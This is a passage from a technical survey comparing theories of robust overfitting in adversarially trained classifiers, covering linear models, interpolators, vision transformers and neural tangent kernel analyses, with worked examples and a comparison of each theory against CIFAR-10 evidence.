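An example shows why the wrong labels do so little harm. Let $d = 10{,}000$, $n = 50$ and $\|\mu\|_2 = 10$, with five wrong labels. Training starts with all weights at zero, where an attack has no effect, so the first step gives weights proportional to $w = \sum_i y_ix_i$.

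Each training input has a squared length of about 10,100, so its own term in $w$ adds about 10,100 to its margin. The inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, so for a wrongly labelled example, the other 49 together subtract only about 4,100. This leaves a margin of about 6,000, so the classifier reproduces the wrong label.

The five mislabeled examples cancel the signal from five correct ones, which leaves $w$ equal to $40\mu$ plus noise. The average margin on a new input is 4,000. Dividing by the length of $w$, about 812, gives a normalized margin of 4.9 with a standard deviation of 1. An $\ell_2$ attack with $\varepsilon = 2$ lowers this to 2.9, so it defeats only about 0.2% of correct predictions. The mislabeled training examples have a normalized margin of about 7.4, so the classifier still fits their labels under the same attack. It fits all 50 attacked examples, and its robust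 error is about 10.2%, against a minimum of about 10%.

Chen and colleagues prove that the losses on all training examples stay within a constant factor of one another, so the small minority with wrong labels never dominates the gradient, even in later steps.

The bound converges very slowly because, at step $t$, it subtracts an extra term of order $\|\mu\|_2\log n/\log t$ inside the bracket. With a constant of one, this term would take about $10^{17}$ steps to fall below 1 in the numerical case. The bound also improves steadily with training, which is the opposite of robust overfitting.

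The theorem allows only much smaller perturbations in norms close to $\ell_\infty$, the usual norm for images. In these norms, $\varepsilon$ must be of order $\|\mu\|_2/d$, which is 0.001 in the numerical case, even though an evenly spread $\mu$ has a signal of 0.1 in every coordinate.

In simulations with 50 training examples and 10% flipped labels, Chen and colleagues reached zero training error every time. Robust error fell towards 10% as $d$ grew when $\|\mu\|_2$ was $d^{0.3}$ or $d^{0.4}$, but eventually rose when $\|\mu\|_2$ was $d^{0.2}$, as the theory predicts. However, the attacks were weak. At $d = 2{,}500$ and $\|\mu\|_2 = d^{0.3}$, the $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1 was only 1% of $\|\mu\|_2$.

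Wang et al. object that Chen and colleagues never prove that the robust training error is small. A proof looks easy to add, because the weights converge in direction to the maximum-margin solution under attack, which classifies every attacked training example correctly.

Wang et al. prove the corresponding result for two-layer networks with flipped labels, including zero robust training error. The networks' robust test error approaches the noise rate when $n$ is much larger than $d(1+\varepsilon)^2/\|\mu\|_2^4$. This bound therefore improves with more data, whereas the limiting bound of Chen et al. does not contain $n$. Wang et al. see no conflict with the experiments of Rice et al., because their own theorem assumes a particular distribution and a limited perturbation radius.

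In the published version of their paper, Chen and colleagues tested whether the distribution matters for real images. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to CIFAR-10, kept only the images likely under it, and adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on them. Overfitting was much milder than on the original data, and almost harmless when the task was to tell airplanes from automobiles. But the filter probably also removes unusual images that are hard to classify. Lee and Chung's experiments suggest that such images cause much of the overfitting, so the test does not isolate the effect of the Gaussian shape.

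### Noise stored in weak features

Hao and Zhang (2024) reach the opposite conclusion for linear regression in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*. They study the minimum-norm interpolator, trained on unperturbed inputs and responses with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The inputs vary a lot in a few directions and slightly in a great many others. Let $s$ be the total variance of these weak directions.

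The weak directions are what makes the overfitting benign without an attack. Suppose there are $D$ of them, each with variance $s/D$, and $D$ is much larger than $n$. The weak parts of two training inputs are then nearly at right angles, and each has a squared length of about $s$. To fit a noise value $\xi_i$, the interpolator adds $\xi_i/s$ times the weak part of $x_i$ to its weights. Over all $n$ examples, this gives

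$$\text{squared length of the added weights} \approx \frac{n\sigma^2}{s}, \qquad \text{added standard risk} \approx \frac sD\cdot\frac{n\sigma^2}{s} = \frac{n\sigma^2}{D}.$$

New inputs barely vary along the added weights, so the standard risk is small. But an attacker can move the input along them, and each unit of movement changes the prediction by $\sqrt{n\sigma^2/s}$.

Hao and Zhang prove that if $\sigma^2$ is much larger than $s/n$, the standard risk can tend to zero while the robust risk tends to infinity at every fixed radius. They prove a similar result for very wide two-layer networks whose weights barely move during training.

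This example has one strong direction, with variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and uses $n = 1{,}000$, $D = 100{,}000$, $s = 10$ and $\sigma = 1$. The table compares the interpolator with ridge regression at $\lambda = 0.09$. The attack may move the input in any direction, so even the true weights have some robust risk.

| Weights | Standard risk | Robust risk, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ | Robust risk, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
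|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolator | 0.011 | 0.085 | 1.19 |
| Ridge | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.05 |
| True weights | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |

Without label noise, the interpolator is a projection of the true weights, so it cannot be longer than they are. Hao and Zhang conclude that it is always robust in this case, meaning that its robust risk stays bounded. This is compatible with Donhauser and colleagues' finding of modest losses in robustness even without noise.

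Ridge regression improves both risks in the table, but Hao and Zhang prove that it cannot always improve both. Under further assumptions, any penalty strong enough to keep the robust risk bounded makes the standard risk larger than the interpolator's by a factor that grows without limit. The standard risk may still tend to zero, but more slowly than the interpolator's.

Those assumptions require the variances and the true weights to decline slowly from one direction to the next. In the table, the signal lies in a single strong direction, so a penalty can suppress the weak directions with little loss of signal. One of Hao and Zhang's examples of slow decline has $e^{n^{3/4}}$ dimensions, or about $10^{77}$ for 1,000 training examples.

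### Why the answers differ

Both proofs rely on training inputs that are nearly at right angles, which lets a model fit one example's noise without much effect on the others. The proofs differ in how much weight the model needs to fit the noise. For the inputs of Chen and colleagues, $s$ is about $d$, which is at least of order $n^2$, so fitting the noise adds very little weight. In the case with 50 examples, Hao and Zhang's theorem would apply only if the noise variance were well above $s/n = 200$, but flipping 10% of $\pm 1$ labels gives a variance of only 0.36. Hao and Zhang also attribute the difference to the low noise in the favourable theorem.

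The choice between regression and classification matters less. Suppose we use the interpolator in the table to classify inputs whose strong coordinate is $1$ or $-1$. An attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowers the margin by about 1.0, enough to reverse a typical prediction.

Adversarial training does not explain the difference either, since much of the robustness comes from the inputs in Chen and colleagues' proof. Setting the training radius to zero in that proof leaves the classifier at least as well aligned with $\mu$, so standard training would also give a classifier that resists moderate $\ell_2$ attacks.

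In regression, adversarial training can help by penalizing long weight vectors. For an example with residual $r_i$, it adds $2\varepsilon|r_i|\,\|\theta\|_2 + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the squared loss. The first term penalizes length more when the fit is poor, and the second is a ridge penalty. However, these terms do not prevent a perfect fit below the threshold radius that Ribeiro and colleagues found. The threshold is about 0.03 in the example with weak features, so adversarial training at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would shrink the weights, but at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ it would return the interpolator, whose robust risk is six times that of ridge regression.

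### When the attacker can reach a training point

The theorem of Peng and Yang covers every interpolator, however trained, so it might seem to rule out the favourable result. They consider noisy observations of a smooth function on a $d$-dimensional cube. An interpolator must return the noisy value $y_i$ at the training input $x_i$. If a new input lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x_i$, the attacker can move it to $x_i$ and cause an error as large as the noise in $y_i$.

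The number of training inputs within the attacker's reach is of order $n\varepsilon^d$. When this number is small, a perfect fit adds a term of the same order to the best achievable robust risk. Once it reaches order one, the robust risk of an interpolator can no longer tend to zero, and it grows like $\log(n\varepsilon^d)$ when many points are in reach. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size", because more data puts more noisy points within reach. A model can avoid the extra risk by leaving errors of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ on the training data, about the size of the largest noise values.

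Their simulations show the effect in one dimension. With 80 training points on an interval of length 4, about two points lie within 0.05 of a typical input. For one test function, raising the attack size $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.05 increased the median robust loss from 0.072 to 0.158 for a local polynomial fit and from 0.093 to 0.827 for an interpolator.

High-dimensional inputs are usually too far apart for an attack on one to reach another. In the Gaussian case with $d = 10{,}000$, two inputs are typically about 141 apart, so an attack of radius 2 reaches no training point. CIFAR-10 seems similar, since Yang and colleagues found that its training images are well separated even with random labels. Noise at training points within an attack's reach therefore probably explains little of the robust error on CIFAR-10.

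### More parameters without a perfect fit

Extra parameters can reduce robustness even when the model does not interpolate. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, analysed random-features regression, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so adversarial training adjusts only the $P$ output weights. The inputs are standard normal, the true rule is linear with a weight vector of length 1, and the attack uses the $\ell_2$ norm. They derived an exact formula for the limiting robust risk as $P$, $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, and gradient descent with $d = 100$ and $n = 300$ matched it closely.

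Without an attack, the risk peaks at $P = n$ and then falls, reaching its minimum with infinitely many features. Under attack, this advantage of very large models can disappear:

- With three examples per dimension, no noise and $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5, the robust risk is lowest at a finite $P$ above $n$ and rises beyond it.
- At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, some settings with at least 100 examples per dimension have a robust risk that rises with every added feature.
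- At $\varepsilon = 1$ and above, the risk rises to a peak and then falls, but it never drops below that of a model that always predicts zero.

The last case is extreme because an attack of radius 1 can change the true response by a full standard deviation. Still, the training algorithm could have returned zero weights, and instead it returned weights that did better on the training sample and worse on new data.

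Hassani and Javanmard argue that a smaller model may be more robust because its lower accuracy on the training points allows it to be flatter around them. This is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, which shows only that a model needs many parameters if it must both be smooth and fit the noise. Their argument applies less well to deep networks. Rice and colleagues found that doubling the width lowered robust error, perhaps because a real network can use the extra width to learn better features.

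### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and weights them using a mechanism called attention. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed adversarial training of a simplified two-layer version. As in Li and Li's model, one patch contains the signal and the others contain Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $p$ coordinates. Here each class has its own signal vector, $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$, and the two are at right angles and have the same length $\|\mu\|_2$. An attacker can change every patch by up to $\varepsilon$.

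Because the labels are all correct, "benign overfitting" here means only that the network fits its training data almost perfectly and still generalizes, although it could have memorized the noise patches instead.

The signal-to-noise ratio is $\mathrm{SNR} = \|\mu\|_2/(\sigma\sqrt p)$. Let $h_0$ be the target for the adversarial training loss, and let $m$ be the length of the vectors that attention compares. The theory has three regimes:

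| Radius | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to order $\|\mu\|_2/\log m$ | $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ at least a constant | Attention learns to favour the signal, much as in standard training |
| From there to a constant multiple of $\|\mu\|_2$ | $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ at least of order $1/h_0$ | Attention stays almost uniform and the network behaves like a linear model |
| At least $\|\mu\|_2$ | none | Every classifier has a robust error of at least 25% |

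With a small radius, attention and the rest of the network reinforce each other. More attention on the signal patch strengthens the network's response to the signal, which produces larger gradients that increase attention further. A moderate attack cancels the difference between signal and noise in the attention scores, so this process never starts. The linear model can still learn the signal, but training takes longer by a factor equal to the number of patches. In both regimes, the robust test error is at most

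$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{C(\|\mu\|_2 - \varepsilon)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The middle regime has to end earlier than Zhang and colleagues' bound suggests, although they describe their radius as almost tight. The two signals are about $1.41\|\mu\|_2$ apart, so an attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.71\|\mu\|_2$ can move both to the midpoint. The classes then look identical, so no classifier can have a robust error below 50%. The "constant multiple" in the table must therefore be less than about 0.71.

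Zhang and colleagues ran synthetic experiments with 2 to 22 training examples of 16 patches each, $p = 1{,}024$ and an SNR between 0.16 and 16. As predicted, robust test accuracy rose from low to high across a boundary where $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ was roughly constant. At low SNR, the training loss still reached its target, but robust test accuracy did not consistently improve.

This agreement goes beyond what the theorem covers. For 22 examples and the target loss of 0.01, the theorem requires about $2\times10^{13}$ numbers per patch, ignoring constants. The main experiments also used a radius of only 5% of the signal length, so they mostly test the first regime.

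Zhang and colleagues report similar boundaries on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, including for a realistic vision transformer. They rescaled each image to the same length and added Gaussian noise to control the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). These experiments show that added noise can make a close fit harmful, but they don't measure how much comparable noise ordinary photographs contain.

### What decides whether fitting is harmful

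The table sets the theorems side by side.

| Work | Data and noise | Estimator | Adversarially trained? | Radius | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Two classes, $d$ at least of order $n^2$, few flipped labels | Linear classifier | Yes | Moderate | Robust error near the noise rate |
| Wang et al. | Similar | Two-layer network | Yes | Moderate, below $\|\mu\|_2$ | Robust error near the noise rate |
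| Hao and Zhang | Linear rule, many weak directions, noise variance far above $s/n$ | Minimum-norm interpolator | No | Any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ | Robust risk diverges, standard risk vanishes |
| Peng and Yang | Smooth function, Gaussian noise | Any interpolator | Either | $n\varepsilon^d$ of order one or more | Robust risk cannot vanish |
| Hassani and Javanmard | Linear rule, with or without noise | Random features, no interpolation | Yes | Weak to strong | More features can raise robust risk |
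| Zhang and colleagues | Signal and noise patches, correct labels | Two-layer vision transformer | Yes | Below about $0.71\|\mu\|_2$ | Robust error near zero if $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is large |

For linear models, the most useful quantity is $n\sigma^2/s$, the squared length of the weights that store the noise. A perfect fit is harmless when the length of these weights, multiplied by $\varepsilon$, is small compared with the response to the signal. The length grows when there is more noise or when the directions that store the noise have a smaller total variance. The radius $\varepsilon$ must also be small compared with the signal, or even a classifier that memorizes nothing will fail.

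More training examples can improve or reduce robustness. They help a model find a signal that the examples share, as in the results of Wang et al. and Zhang et al. But if the weak directions stay the same, each additional noisy label also increases the norm of the weights that store the noise. The net effect depends on whether the training algorithm uses the extra data to strengthen the signal or to fit each new noisy label exactly.

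## Why would a wide network lose robustness it had already gained?

Few of the theories so far describe a network that becomes robust and then loses that robustness. Li and Li's three-phase account ends in a poor state but doesn't show that an earlier one was better, and the stopping time in Xiao and colleagues' stability bound comes from an upper limit on the error rather than the error itself. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, derived a formula for the output of a very wide network at every moment of adversarial training. As training time grows, the output approaches the solution that standard training would give. They conclude that long adversarial training eventually removes the robustness it produced, and call this degeneration.

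### A wide network as a linear model

Training changes each parameter of a very wide network only slightly, because so many parameters share the work of changing the output. The network $f_\theta$ therefore stays close to its first-order expansion around the initial parameters $\theta_0$:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_0(x) + \langle \nabla_\theta f_0(x),\, \theta - \theta_0\rangle.$$

This model is linear in the parameters, though not in $x$, and the gradients $\nabla_\theta f_0(x)$ are its fixed features. Their inner product is the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

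$$k(x, x') = \langle \nabla_\theta f_0(x),\, \nabla_\theta f_0(x')\rangle.$$

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on the input $x'$ changes the network's output at $x$. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the kernel in 2018 and proved that it approaches a fixed function as the layers widen. This function depends on neither the random initial weights nor the training time.

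Take a network with one output, trained on the squared loss in infinitesimal steps. Let $X$ be the training inputs, $y$ their labels and $K$ the matrix of kernel values between them. The vector of training errors $r = f_t(X) - y$ then follows $dr/dt = -Kr$, and the output on any input is

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + k(x, X)\,K^{-1}\big(I - e^{-Kt}\big)\big(y - f_0(X)\big).$$

As $t$ grows, the exponential vanishes and the network fits every label. This limit is the kernel solution.

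### How the attack enters the formula

Fu and Wang drop the limit on the perturbation because it is awkward to handle in continuous time. Their attacker starts at $x_i$ and performs gradient ascent on the loss for a fixed search time $S$, at a search rate $\omega_i(t)$ that can change during training. A higher rate gives a stronger attack.

They also keep the network's gradient with respect to the input at its initial value. Let $g_i$ be the squared length of that gradient at $x_i$. Under the squared loss, the error then grows exponentially during the search, and the attack multiplies it by

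$$m_i(t) = e^{g_i\,\omega_i(t)\,S}.$$

Training uses these larger errors, so $dr/dt = -K\,\mathrm{diag}(m_i)\,r$. Fu and Wang's formula for adversarial training is the one above with $e^{-Kt}$ replaced by $e^{-K\Xi(t)}$, where

$$\Xi(t) = \mathrm{diag}\Big(\int_0^t m_1(\tau)\,d\tau,\ \dots,\ \int_0^t m_n(\tau)\,d\tau\Big).$$

The two formulas differ only in the matrix $\Xi(t)$. Without an attack, every $m_i$ is 1 and $\Xi(t)$ is $t$ times the identity. Adversarial training in these equations is therefore standard training with a weight $m_i$ on each example.

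Suppose there is one training example with label 1, its kernel value with itself is 1, the initial output is 0, and the attack always doubles the error. After training for time $t$, the output on that example is $1 - e^{-t}$ without the attack and $1 - e^{-2t}$ with it.

| Time | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.632 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.865 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.982 |
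| 5 | 0.993 | 1.000 |

The difference disappears, as degeneration requires. But adversarial training passes through the same functions as standard training, only twice as fast, so it never produces a more robust function.

The same is true for any number of examples if all the weights are equal. This case matters for ReLU networks because, in the infinite-width limit, half the units in each layer are active on any input, so $g_i$ is the same for every example. Adversarial training can then differ from a faster standard run only if the search rates are unequal, and the theory does not determine those rates.

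With unequal weights, adversarial training follows a different path from standard training. Suppose a second example has label $-1$ and a kernel value of 0.5 with the first, and a new input has a kernel value of 0.7 with each. Under standard training, the network's output on the new input stays at 0 throughout. If the attack quadruples the first example's error and leaves the second's unchanged, that output rises to 0.34 at $t = 0.5$, then falls to 0.14 at $t = 2$ and 0.02 at $t = 5$.

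### Why the effect fades

The search can only increase an error, so every $m_i$ is at least 1 and every diagonal entry of $\Xi(t)$ is at least $t$. These entries all grow without limit, so $e^{-K\Xi(t)}$ shrinks to zero and the kernel solution remains.

Fu and Wang prove this for small perturbations. They suggest that large ones might prevent degeneration, because some entries of $\Xi(t)$ could grow much faster than others. The exception looks unnecessary, since the network still learns the slower examples eventually. The quantity $r^\top K^{-1} r$ changes at the rate

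$$-2\sum_i m_i r_i^2 \;\le\; -2\sum_i r_i^2,$$

so it falls to zero for attacks of any strength, provided $K$ is invertible.

This argument also avoids a flaw in the published derivation, which combines matrix exponentials as if the matrices commuted. The resulting closed form is exact for one example, or when the weights keep fixed proportions during training. It isn't exact in general, but its limit is still correct.

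Fu and Wang infer that $\Xi(t)$ contains all the robustness that adversarial training adds, but they do not prove that the network is more robust at any point during training than in the limit.

### An attack that disappears

The search multiplies the existing error, so it has no effect on an example that the network fits perfectly. An attacker with radius $\varepsilon$ can still shift the output on that example by about $\varepsilon$ times the output's sensitivity to the input. Suppose this shift is 0.1 in the one-example case. The size of the error is then $1.1e^{-t} - 0.1$, which reaches zero at $t \approx 2.4$. The search rate would have to become infinite by that time to reproduce this attack, but the theorem assumes that the rate is continuous for all time.

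Freezing the input gradient is a more serious restriction, because adversarial training is supposed to make the network less sensitive to its input. With the gradient frozen, Fu and Wang's equations lack the penalty on long weight vectors that, in adversarially trained linear regression, prevents a perfect fit at larger radii.

The approximation is justified in the limit where the input dimension goes to infinity along with the layer widths, because a perturbation of bounded Euclidean length is then negligible relative to the input. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of fixed radius may not be negligible, because its Euclidean length can grow as fast as the input's.

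The linear approximation holds over any fixed time span $[0, T]$ as the widths grow, whereas degeneration happens as $t \to \infty$. One can still choose $T$ large enough for the linear model to come close to the kernel solution, and then choose a network wide enough to follow the linear model until $T$. But the required width may grow with $T$, and the theorem does not cover what the network does after $T$. For standard training, *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) uses a bound that covers all times at once.

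The closed form also requires the squared loss. With the usual classification loss, the outputs keep growing after the network has classified every example correctly, so training does not converge to this kind of kernel solution.

### Adv-NTK and the CIFAR-10 experiments

Fu and Wang turned the formula into Adv-NTK, a training method for infinitely wide networks that treats the diagonal entries of $\Xi$ as free parameters. They built the kernel from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, so with ten classes there are 100,000 diagonal entries. They then attacked 2,000 held-out training images with PGD and adjusted the entries to lower the loss on the attacked images.

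They compared Adv-NTK with the kernel solution for all 12,000 images and with ordinary adversarial training of finite networks on the same images. The finite networks had 512 units per hidden layer or 256 convolutional channels and trained for 20,000 steps (about 213 passes over the data). The table gives robust test accuracy in percent under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Ordinary, 4/255 | Kernel solution, 4/255 | Adv-NTK, 4/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Kernel solution, 8/255 | Adv-NTK, 8/255 |
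|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 30.64 | 9.93 | 27.35 | 26.93 | 2.81 | 23.45 |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 28.70 | 16.24 | 29.04 | 21.05 | 4.74 | 21.90 |
| Fully connected, 8 layers | 10.00 | 22.44 | 30.56 | 10.00 | 8.23 | 20.91 |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 10.00 | 24.43 | 30.91 | 10.00 | 10.04 | 20.21 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 18.29 | 5.01 | 29.31 | 12.62 | 1.31 | 26.79 |
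| Convolutional, 10 layers | 10.00 | 16.02 | 26.61 | 10.00 | 3.50 | 13.13 |

Adv-NTK is more robust than the kernel solution in every row. Its lead over ordinary training in the deep networks means little, because ordinary training gave exactly 10% accuracy in all three runs, which is what a network gets by giving every image the same label. Those networks failed to train, which is a different problem from robust overfitting.

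Adv-NTK's gains show that some choice of entries in $\Xi(t)$ makes a kernel model more robust, but not that adversarial training produces those entries. Adv-NTK fits the entries to attacked validation images, whereas in the theory they follow from the attack on the training images. Fu and Wang still take the gains as evidence that $\Xi(t)$ captures the robustness from adversarial training. The experiment also lacks a baseline that gives every entry the same value, which amounts to stopping standard training early. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from weighting the examples differently.

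### Do the learning curves fall to the kernel solution?

In most of the CIFAR-10 runs, robust test accuracy rose quickly and then declined slowly, but it did not fall close to the kernel solution's accuracy. The three-layer fully connected network ended almost 21 points above the kernel solution at 4/255 and 24 points above it at 8/255. Adv-NTK often matched or beat the final networks but not the best ones seen during training, which Fu and Wang attribute to the nonlinearity of finite networks.

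On SVHN, the robust accuracy at 4/255 of a network with five convolutional layers rose throughout training and ended at 54.5%, compared with 11.6% for the kernel solution. Fu and Wang suggest that 20,000 steps were too few for the decline to begin. Longer training might also bring the CIFAR-10 networks closer to the kernel solution, because the time this takes depends on the smallest eigenvalue of $K$, which can be tiny.

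Other evidence makes this defence less convincing. The network that Schmidt and colleagues trained to fit all of CIFAR-10 under attack still had 47% robust test accuracy. Standard training leaves almost no robust accuracy at comparable radii, so fitting the training data nearly perfectly had not brought the network back close to the standard solution.

Degeneration is also inconsistent with the results on training data. In Rice and colleagues' runs, robust training accuracy kept rising. If the network had become equivalent to a standard one, it would have been easy to attack on its training images too, so this accuracy should eventually have fallen.

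### Losing robustness under standard training

A fixed kernel offers a reason for the robust early phase, which Fu and Wang's proof does not explain. During training, the error along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$. At $t = 1$, the network has learned almost everything along a direction with $\lambda = 10$ but only 1% along one with $\lambda = 0.01$. According to *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022), robust features tend to correspond to the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. Fitting a component of size $c$ adds $c^2/\lambda$ to the squared length of the parameter change, so a component of the same size requires a larger change along a direction learned later.

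This explanation also applies to standard training, where Hou and colleagues proved a version of it for regression with noisy responses and a fixed input dimension $d$. If the true function has smoothness $s > d/2$, stopping at a time of order $n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$ gives the best possible rate of robust risk. When many training points lie within the attacker's reach, the kernel solution has a robust risk of at least order $\log(n\varepsilon^d)$, and the same lower bound already applies after time $n^{1+6/d}$. For $d = 5$, $s = 3$ and $n = 400$ examples, ignoring constants, the good stopping time is about 26 and the lower bound applies after about 530,000.

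In their simulations, which included a noisy sine curve and a medical data set with ten inputs, the risk fell and then rose with training time. This happened even at $\varepsilon = 0$, whereas deep networks mostly keep their clean accuracy during robust overfitting. Hou and colleagues match the behavior of deep networks more closely by adding a narrow spike to the kernel. The spike lets the model fit noisy labels with little effect on the clean risk, but the robust risk still diverges.

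Hou and colleagues say that Hao and Zhang's assumptions effectively reduce a wide network to a linear model, and they avoid those assumptions. But their theorem still requires label noise and an attack that can reach other training points. Attacks on CIFAR-10 at the usual radii cannot reach them.

Hou and colleagues also contrast Fu and Wang's conclusion with a 2019 theorem by Gao and colleagues, who proved that adversarial training of a wide network can find the most robust parameters near its initial ones if the training time is suitable. So theorists do not agree that adversarial training must end at the standard solution, even for networks that stay near their initial parameters.

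### Do the features stay fixed?

In Fu and Wang's limit, adversarial and standard training share a kernel, so robustness cannot come from better features. In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) tested this on 18-layer residual networks and found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 quickly produces a different kernel from standard training.

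They then froze the kernel after 100 epochs of adversarial training, discarded the network's predictions, and trained a linear model on the frozen features using only clean images. The linear model reached 55.5% robust test accuracy at $\varepsilon = 4/255$, compared with 51.8% for the adversarially trained network. The robustness was therefore in the features, and 100 epochs of standard training on them did not remove it. With features frozen at around epoch 10, robust accuracy was higher, at 62.1%, so part of the later loss may happen in the features.

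The timing of the kernel's changes is also a problem for a fixed-kernel theory. In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) tracked the kernel through 200 epochs of adversarial training, using the learning-rate schedule of Rice and colleagues. The kernel changed rapidly for about ten epochs, then hardly at all until the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, after which it changed sharply again. Training on clean images instead for the first 100 epochs gave about the same final robustness, which suggests that the later epochs largely determine it. Robust overfitting on this schedule begins shortly after the same cut, so the kernel is probably changing during the period that Fu and Wang's theory needs to explain.

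## Which theories survive tests on deep networks?

Three more explanations of robust overfitting start from experiments on deep networks instead of a mathematical model. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) attributes robust overfitting to the cut in the learning rate, which lets the network fit perturbations that it could not fit before. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) blames the loss that the attacker maximizes. Wei and colleagues argue that the network stops using features that several classes share.

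The next table compares these and the earlier explanations with the six facts from the opening section. An explanation predicts a fact if the fact follows from its theorem or stated mechanism. It permits a fact if it doesn't cover that fact, or needs a further assumption to account for it. It contradicts a fact if it implies something incompatible with that fact.

| Explanation | Large gap | Peak, then fall | Mild in standard training | Grows with $\varepsilon$ | Clean accuracy survives | More data helps |
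|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues: kinks and stability | permits | permits | predicts | permits | permits | permits |
| Li and colleagues: exponential size | predicts | permits | predicts | permits | permits | permits |
| Li and Li: memorized noise | predicts | contradicts | permits | predicts | predicts | contradicts |
| Lee and Chung: unlearnable examples | predicts | permits | permits | permits | permits | permits |
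| Donhauser and colleagues: linear classification | predicts | predicts | permits | permits | contradicts | predicts |
| Schmidt and colleagues: Gaussian classes | predicts | permits | predicts | predicts | permits | predicts |
| Hao and Zhang: noise in weak features | contradicts | permits | predicts | permits | permits | permits |
| Fu and Wang: fixed kernel | contradicts | contradicts | permits | permits | permits | permits |
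| Wang and colleagues: learning-rate cut | predicts | predicts | predicts | predicts | permits | permits |
| Robey and colleagues: attacker's loss | permits | permits | predicts | permits | permits | permits |
| Wei and colleagues: shared features | permits | predicts | permits | predicts | permits | permits |

Stability theory is mostly consistent with the facts, but it does not predict the large gap, because an upper bound can only rule one out. Hao and Zhang's interpolator does not match the large gap because its robust risk is almost as high on its training data as on new data (about 1.0 and 1.2 in the numerical example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$). Fu and Wang's limit has the same problem.

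The learning-rate explanation and the Gaussian model each have four "predicts" entries, the most of any explanation. But the learning-rate entries rest on a verbal argument, which is easier to fit to known facts than a theorem is. Choosing between the explanations will require more specific experiments.

### What goes with a large gap

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. They used three architectures and four training methods (standard training, plain adversarial training and its variants TRADES and MART). They also varied the number of attack steps, the optimizer, the batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. The robust generalization gap ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks classified every training image correctly under a ten-step PGD attack, but none exceeded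 65% robust accuracy on the test set.

Kim and colleagues used only the training data to compute, for each network, measures that theorists had proposed as indicators of generalization. They compared each measure's ranking of the networks with the gap's ranking using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and $-1$ if they are opposite. A $\tau$ of 0.79 means that the rankings agree on about 90% of pairs of networks.

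| Measure, computed on the training data | $\tau$ with the gap | $\tau$ with robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability margin under attack | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Average loss under attack | −0.78 | −0.58 |
| Path norm, a measure of the size of the weights | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting point | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Number of parameters | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Sharpness, the rise in loss when the weights change adversarially | −0.07 | 0.18 |
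| Local Lipschitz constant | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Length of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.17 |

Networks with larger margins had larger gaps between robust training and test accuracy. Kim and colleagues conclude that increasing the margin beyond some point harms robust generalization, and *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) repeats this conclusion. But much of this correlation follows from how the gap is calculated. No network exceeded 65% robust accuracy on the test set, so a network with perfect robust accuracy on its training set must have a gap of at least 35 points. Across all the networks, larger margins also correlated with higher robust test accuracy.

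Robust test accuracy was high when the average training loss under attack was between 0.5 and 1.0, but not when the loss was lowest, which is better evidence of harm. This supports theories in which the last stage of fitting causes the harm, such as Donhauser and colleagues' linear classifier and the memorization models, but it doesn't help to choose between them.

Correlations for weight norms were stronger when the architecture was fixed. The $\tau$ rose to 0.32 for distance from the starting point, and from 0.18 to 0.37 for the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of each layer's summed squared weights). These correlations are modest, but they are in the direction that stability theory and norm-based bounds suggest. The study does not measure $L_z$, the constant that sets the sharpness of the kinks in Xiao and colleagues' bound, so their theory still lacks a direct test.

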